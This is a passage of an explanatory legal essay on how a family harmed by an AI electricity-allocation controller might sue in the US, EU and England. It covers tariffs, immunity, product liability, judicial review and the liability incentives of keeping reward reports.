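A strong negligence case against a utility may still fail. Many American utilities' tariffs, their regulator-approved terms of service, exclude liability for ordinary negligence when supply fails. In 1999 the Texas Supreme Court upheld such a clause against a large store that had lost power. Courts accept these limits mainly because the utility would otherwise pass the cost of claims on to all its customers.

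The family may therefore have to prove gross negligence. A New York grocery chain proved it after the 1977 blackout, in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). The evidence included the conduct of the utility's control-room operator, who had not shed load in time despite being advised to. With a learned controller, there may be no operator who ignored a warning. In Texas, gross negligence requires an extreme risk and a defendant who was actually aware of it and went ahead anyway. A controller can't be aware of a risk in this sense, so the family would need evidence of what the company's managers knew.

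Claims from the 2021 storm show how demanding this is. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court rejected nuisance claims against the state's electricity utilities. It also found the allegations of gross negligence insufficient, but let the claimants amend them.

If a supply failure damages a household's property, German law presumes that the local grid operator was negligent, and the operator has to prove otherwise. Liability for ordinary negligence is capped at €5,000 per customer. The family could get €5,000 towards their pipes without having to explain the neural network, but would have to prove gross negligence to recover the rest. This seems reasonable for small losses but inadequate for a household whose home is ruined.

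The organisation that ordered the cuts may be immune from claims for damages. In *CPS Energy v. ERCOT* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court held 5–4 that ERCOT has the state's immunity from such lawsuits, although it is formally a private non-profit company. The majority considered it an arm of government because the state controls it closely and has given it public functions. If ERCOT ran the controller, this immunity would defeat a claim for damages against it, however careless it had been.

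Its vendor might not share that protection. In an earlier Texas case, *Brown & Gay Engineering v. Olivares* (2015), the court refused immunity to an engineering company that had designed signs for a public toll road, because the company had used its own discretion. So a vendor that chose the reward and observations itself would probably have no immunity, while one that followed a public body's specification in every detail might have an argument for it. The organisation that sets the order of priority would then be more likely to be the one that pays for a mistake.

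### Suing over a defective product

Strict product liability doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. In most US states, though, a claimant who alleges a defective design has to show that a safer alternative was practical. The family could point to the missing alarm. They would also have to persuade a court that the controller is a product rather than a service, and the classification is uncertain for software that a vendor customises for one operator.

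The EU has settled that question by expressly including software and AI in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product, so a vendor can't avoid liability just by saying that the policy changed later.

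The directive makes several of these points easier to prove, which removes much of the difficulty created by an opaque policy. Once the family has presented a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely.

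A breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage creates another presumption of defect, so the AI Act's classification matters again. If the controller is high-risk, the family can look for missing logs or poor testing as breaches. If it's an optimisation tool, there may be no such rules to breach.

The family could claim for the grandmother's injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for the burst pipes and spoiled food. A claim for the lost wages is doubtful unless they resulted from an injury, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It doesn't cover discrimination by itself either, so C's residents couldn't claim under it merely because B lost fewer hours.

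The main dispute would be whether the controller was defective. In a shortage, somebody has to lose supply, so people aren't entitled to expect a controller to keep everyone supplied. They can reasonably expect it to detect that it has left a district without heat for three days. The crashed counter makes the case for a defect fairly strong. The case would be much weaker if the designers had chosen to cut supply to C and the software had worked as intended.

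The directive mainly holds the manufacturer liable. A grid operator that substantially modifies the controller, for example by retraining it with a new reward, can itself become the manufacturer. Electricity also counts as a product, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that a network operator that changes the voltage of electricity can be its producer. That case was about excess voltage, which damages equipment. A household that received no electricity did not receive a defective product, so the family would do better to base its claim on the software.

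The EU has dropped its plan for a separate directive on negligence claims involving AI. According to the Florence School of Regulation, each country's liability law governs harm that the product directive does not cover, such as damage to the network itself from a malfunctioning AI system.

### Asking a court to review the decision

In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The court rarely awards compensation, but it can cancel a decision and make the body decide again. For C's residents, the most useful decision to challenge would be the regulator's approval of the controller, since one successful case could change the rule for future shortages.

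In the US, a federal agency has to consider the relevant evidence and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice, and many states have similar rules. The regulator could explain its approval by comparing the controller with the old rota and stating why it accepted more hours off in C, but "the model selected C" wouldn't be an explanation. The regulator has to know the results, but it doesn't have to explain every neural weight.

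Courts often defer to regulators in an emergency. During the 2021 Texas storm, ERCOT's software was setting prices well below the $9,000 cap even though utilities were shedding load, so the state's utility commission ordered prices up to the cap. The electricity company Luminant challenged the orders, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld them in 2024. The commission had overruled an algorithm on who should pay, and the dispute was about the commission's powers and procedure. A household that challenged load shedding in a similar emergency could expect courts to defer to the regulator too.

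The law's requirements also depend on whether the operator is public or private. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure didn't apply when a privately owned utility cut off a customer. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water v. Craft* (1978), it held that a city-owned utility had to give customers a chance to dispute a bill before cutting them off. Neither case involved a power shortage. A public operator couldn't hold a hearing before each emergency cut, so it would have to provide fair procedure when officials choose the rule for deciding whom to cut off.

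English law has no general duty to give reasons, although courts often require them when fairness demands it. Equality law may help more. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had broken its duty to consider equality when it tried out facial recognition. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, partly because the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The court accepted that this secrecy might be commercially understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force from its duty.

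The same duty covers private organisations when they carry out public functions, which arguably includes a local grid operator running an official rota. The claimants would only have to prove that the operator had failed to investigate whether the controller might discriminate, not that it did. Unusually, an opaque controller makes this claim easier, because an operator that can't examine the software has trouble showing that it considered the effects.

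The main difficulty is the deadline. Claimants in England must normally start a claim for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. The unequal pattern may become visible only after a full winter, too late to challenge the original approval.

### Whether good records help or hurt the company

Gilbert and colleagues argue that documenting a system's design would make its harms foreseeable. If a reward report shows that the designers considered and rejected a limit on how many hours in a row an outage could last, they would struggle to claim later that they didn't foresee a three-day outage. The entry could also help a claimant who has to prove that a safer design was practical, because the vendor's own engineers would have described one.

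A company's lawyers might therefore advise its engineers to put less in writing. This helps little in ordinary negligence cases, where a court asks what a careful company should have known. It helps more where a tariff limits liability to gross negligence and the claimant has to prove actual awareness. In those cases, a company that never calculated how many hours of service each district lost is harder to sue than one that did.

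An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a reward report lets engineers find enough mistakes to cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 4% to 2%, and each failure does $10 million of harm. The report also helps injured people prove their case, so they win 60% of the time instead of 20%.

| | With a reward report | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious failure | 2% | 4% |
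| Expected harm per year | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance that claimants win | 60% | 20% |
| Company's expected compensation per year | $120,000 | $80,000 |

The report prevents half the harm but costs the company $40,000 a year in extra compensation, before counting the work of writing it. If missing records created a presumption against the company, and claimants without a report won 70% of the time, the company's expected compensation without a report would rise to $280,000, and keeping the report would be cheaper. With these figures, keeping the report becomes cheaper once the presumption raises the claimants' chance of winning above 30%.

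Gilbert and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on the surrounding law. The EU directive's presumption applies when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to create technical documents. American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, but usually not one that never created the evidence. US evidence rules offer companies some protection for corrections, since a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. This would largely protect a change log entry that records a fix after the outage, but not an earlier entry recording a complaint that nobody acted on.

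Regulators could remove most of the remaining incentive by requiring every operator of an allocation controller to record how long each area goes without power, whether or not the software is high-risk. If the log showed area C reaching 12, 24 and then 48 hours without power, the company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.
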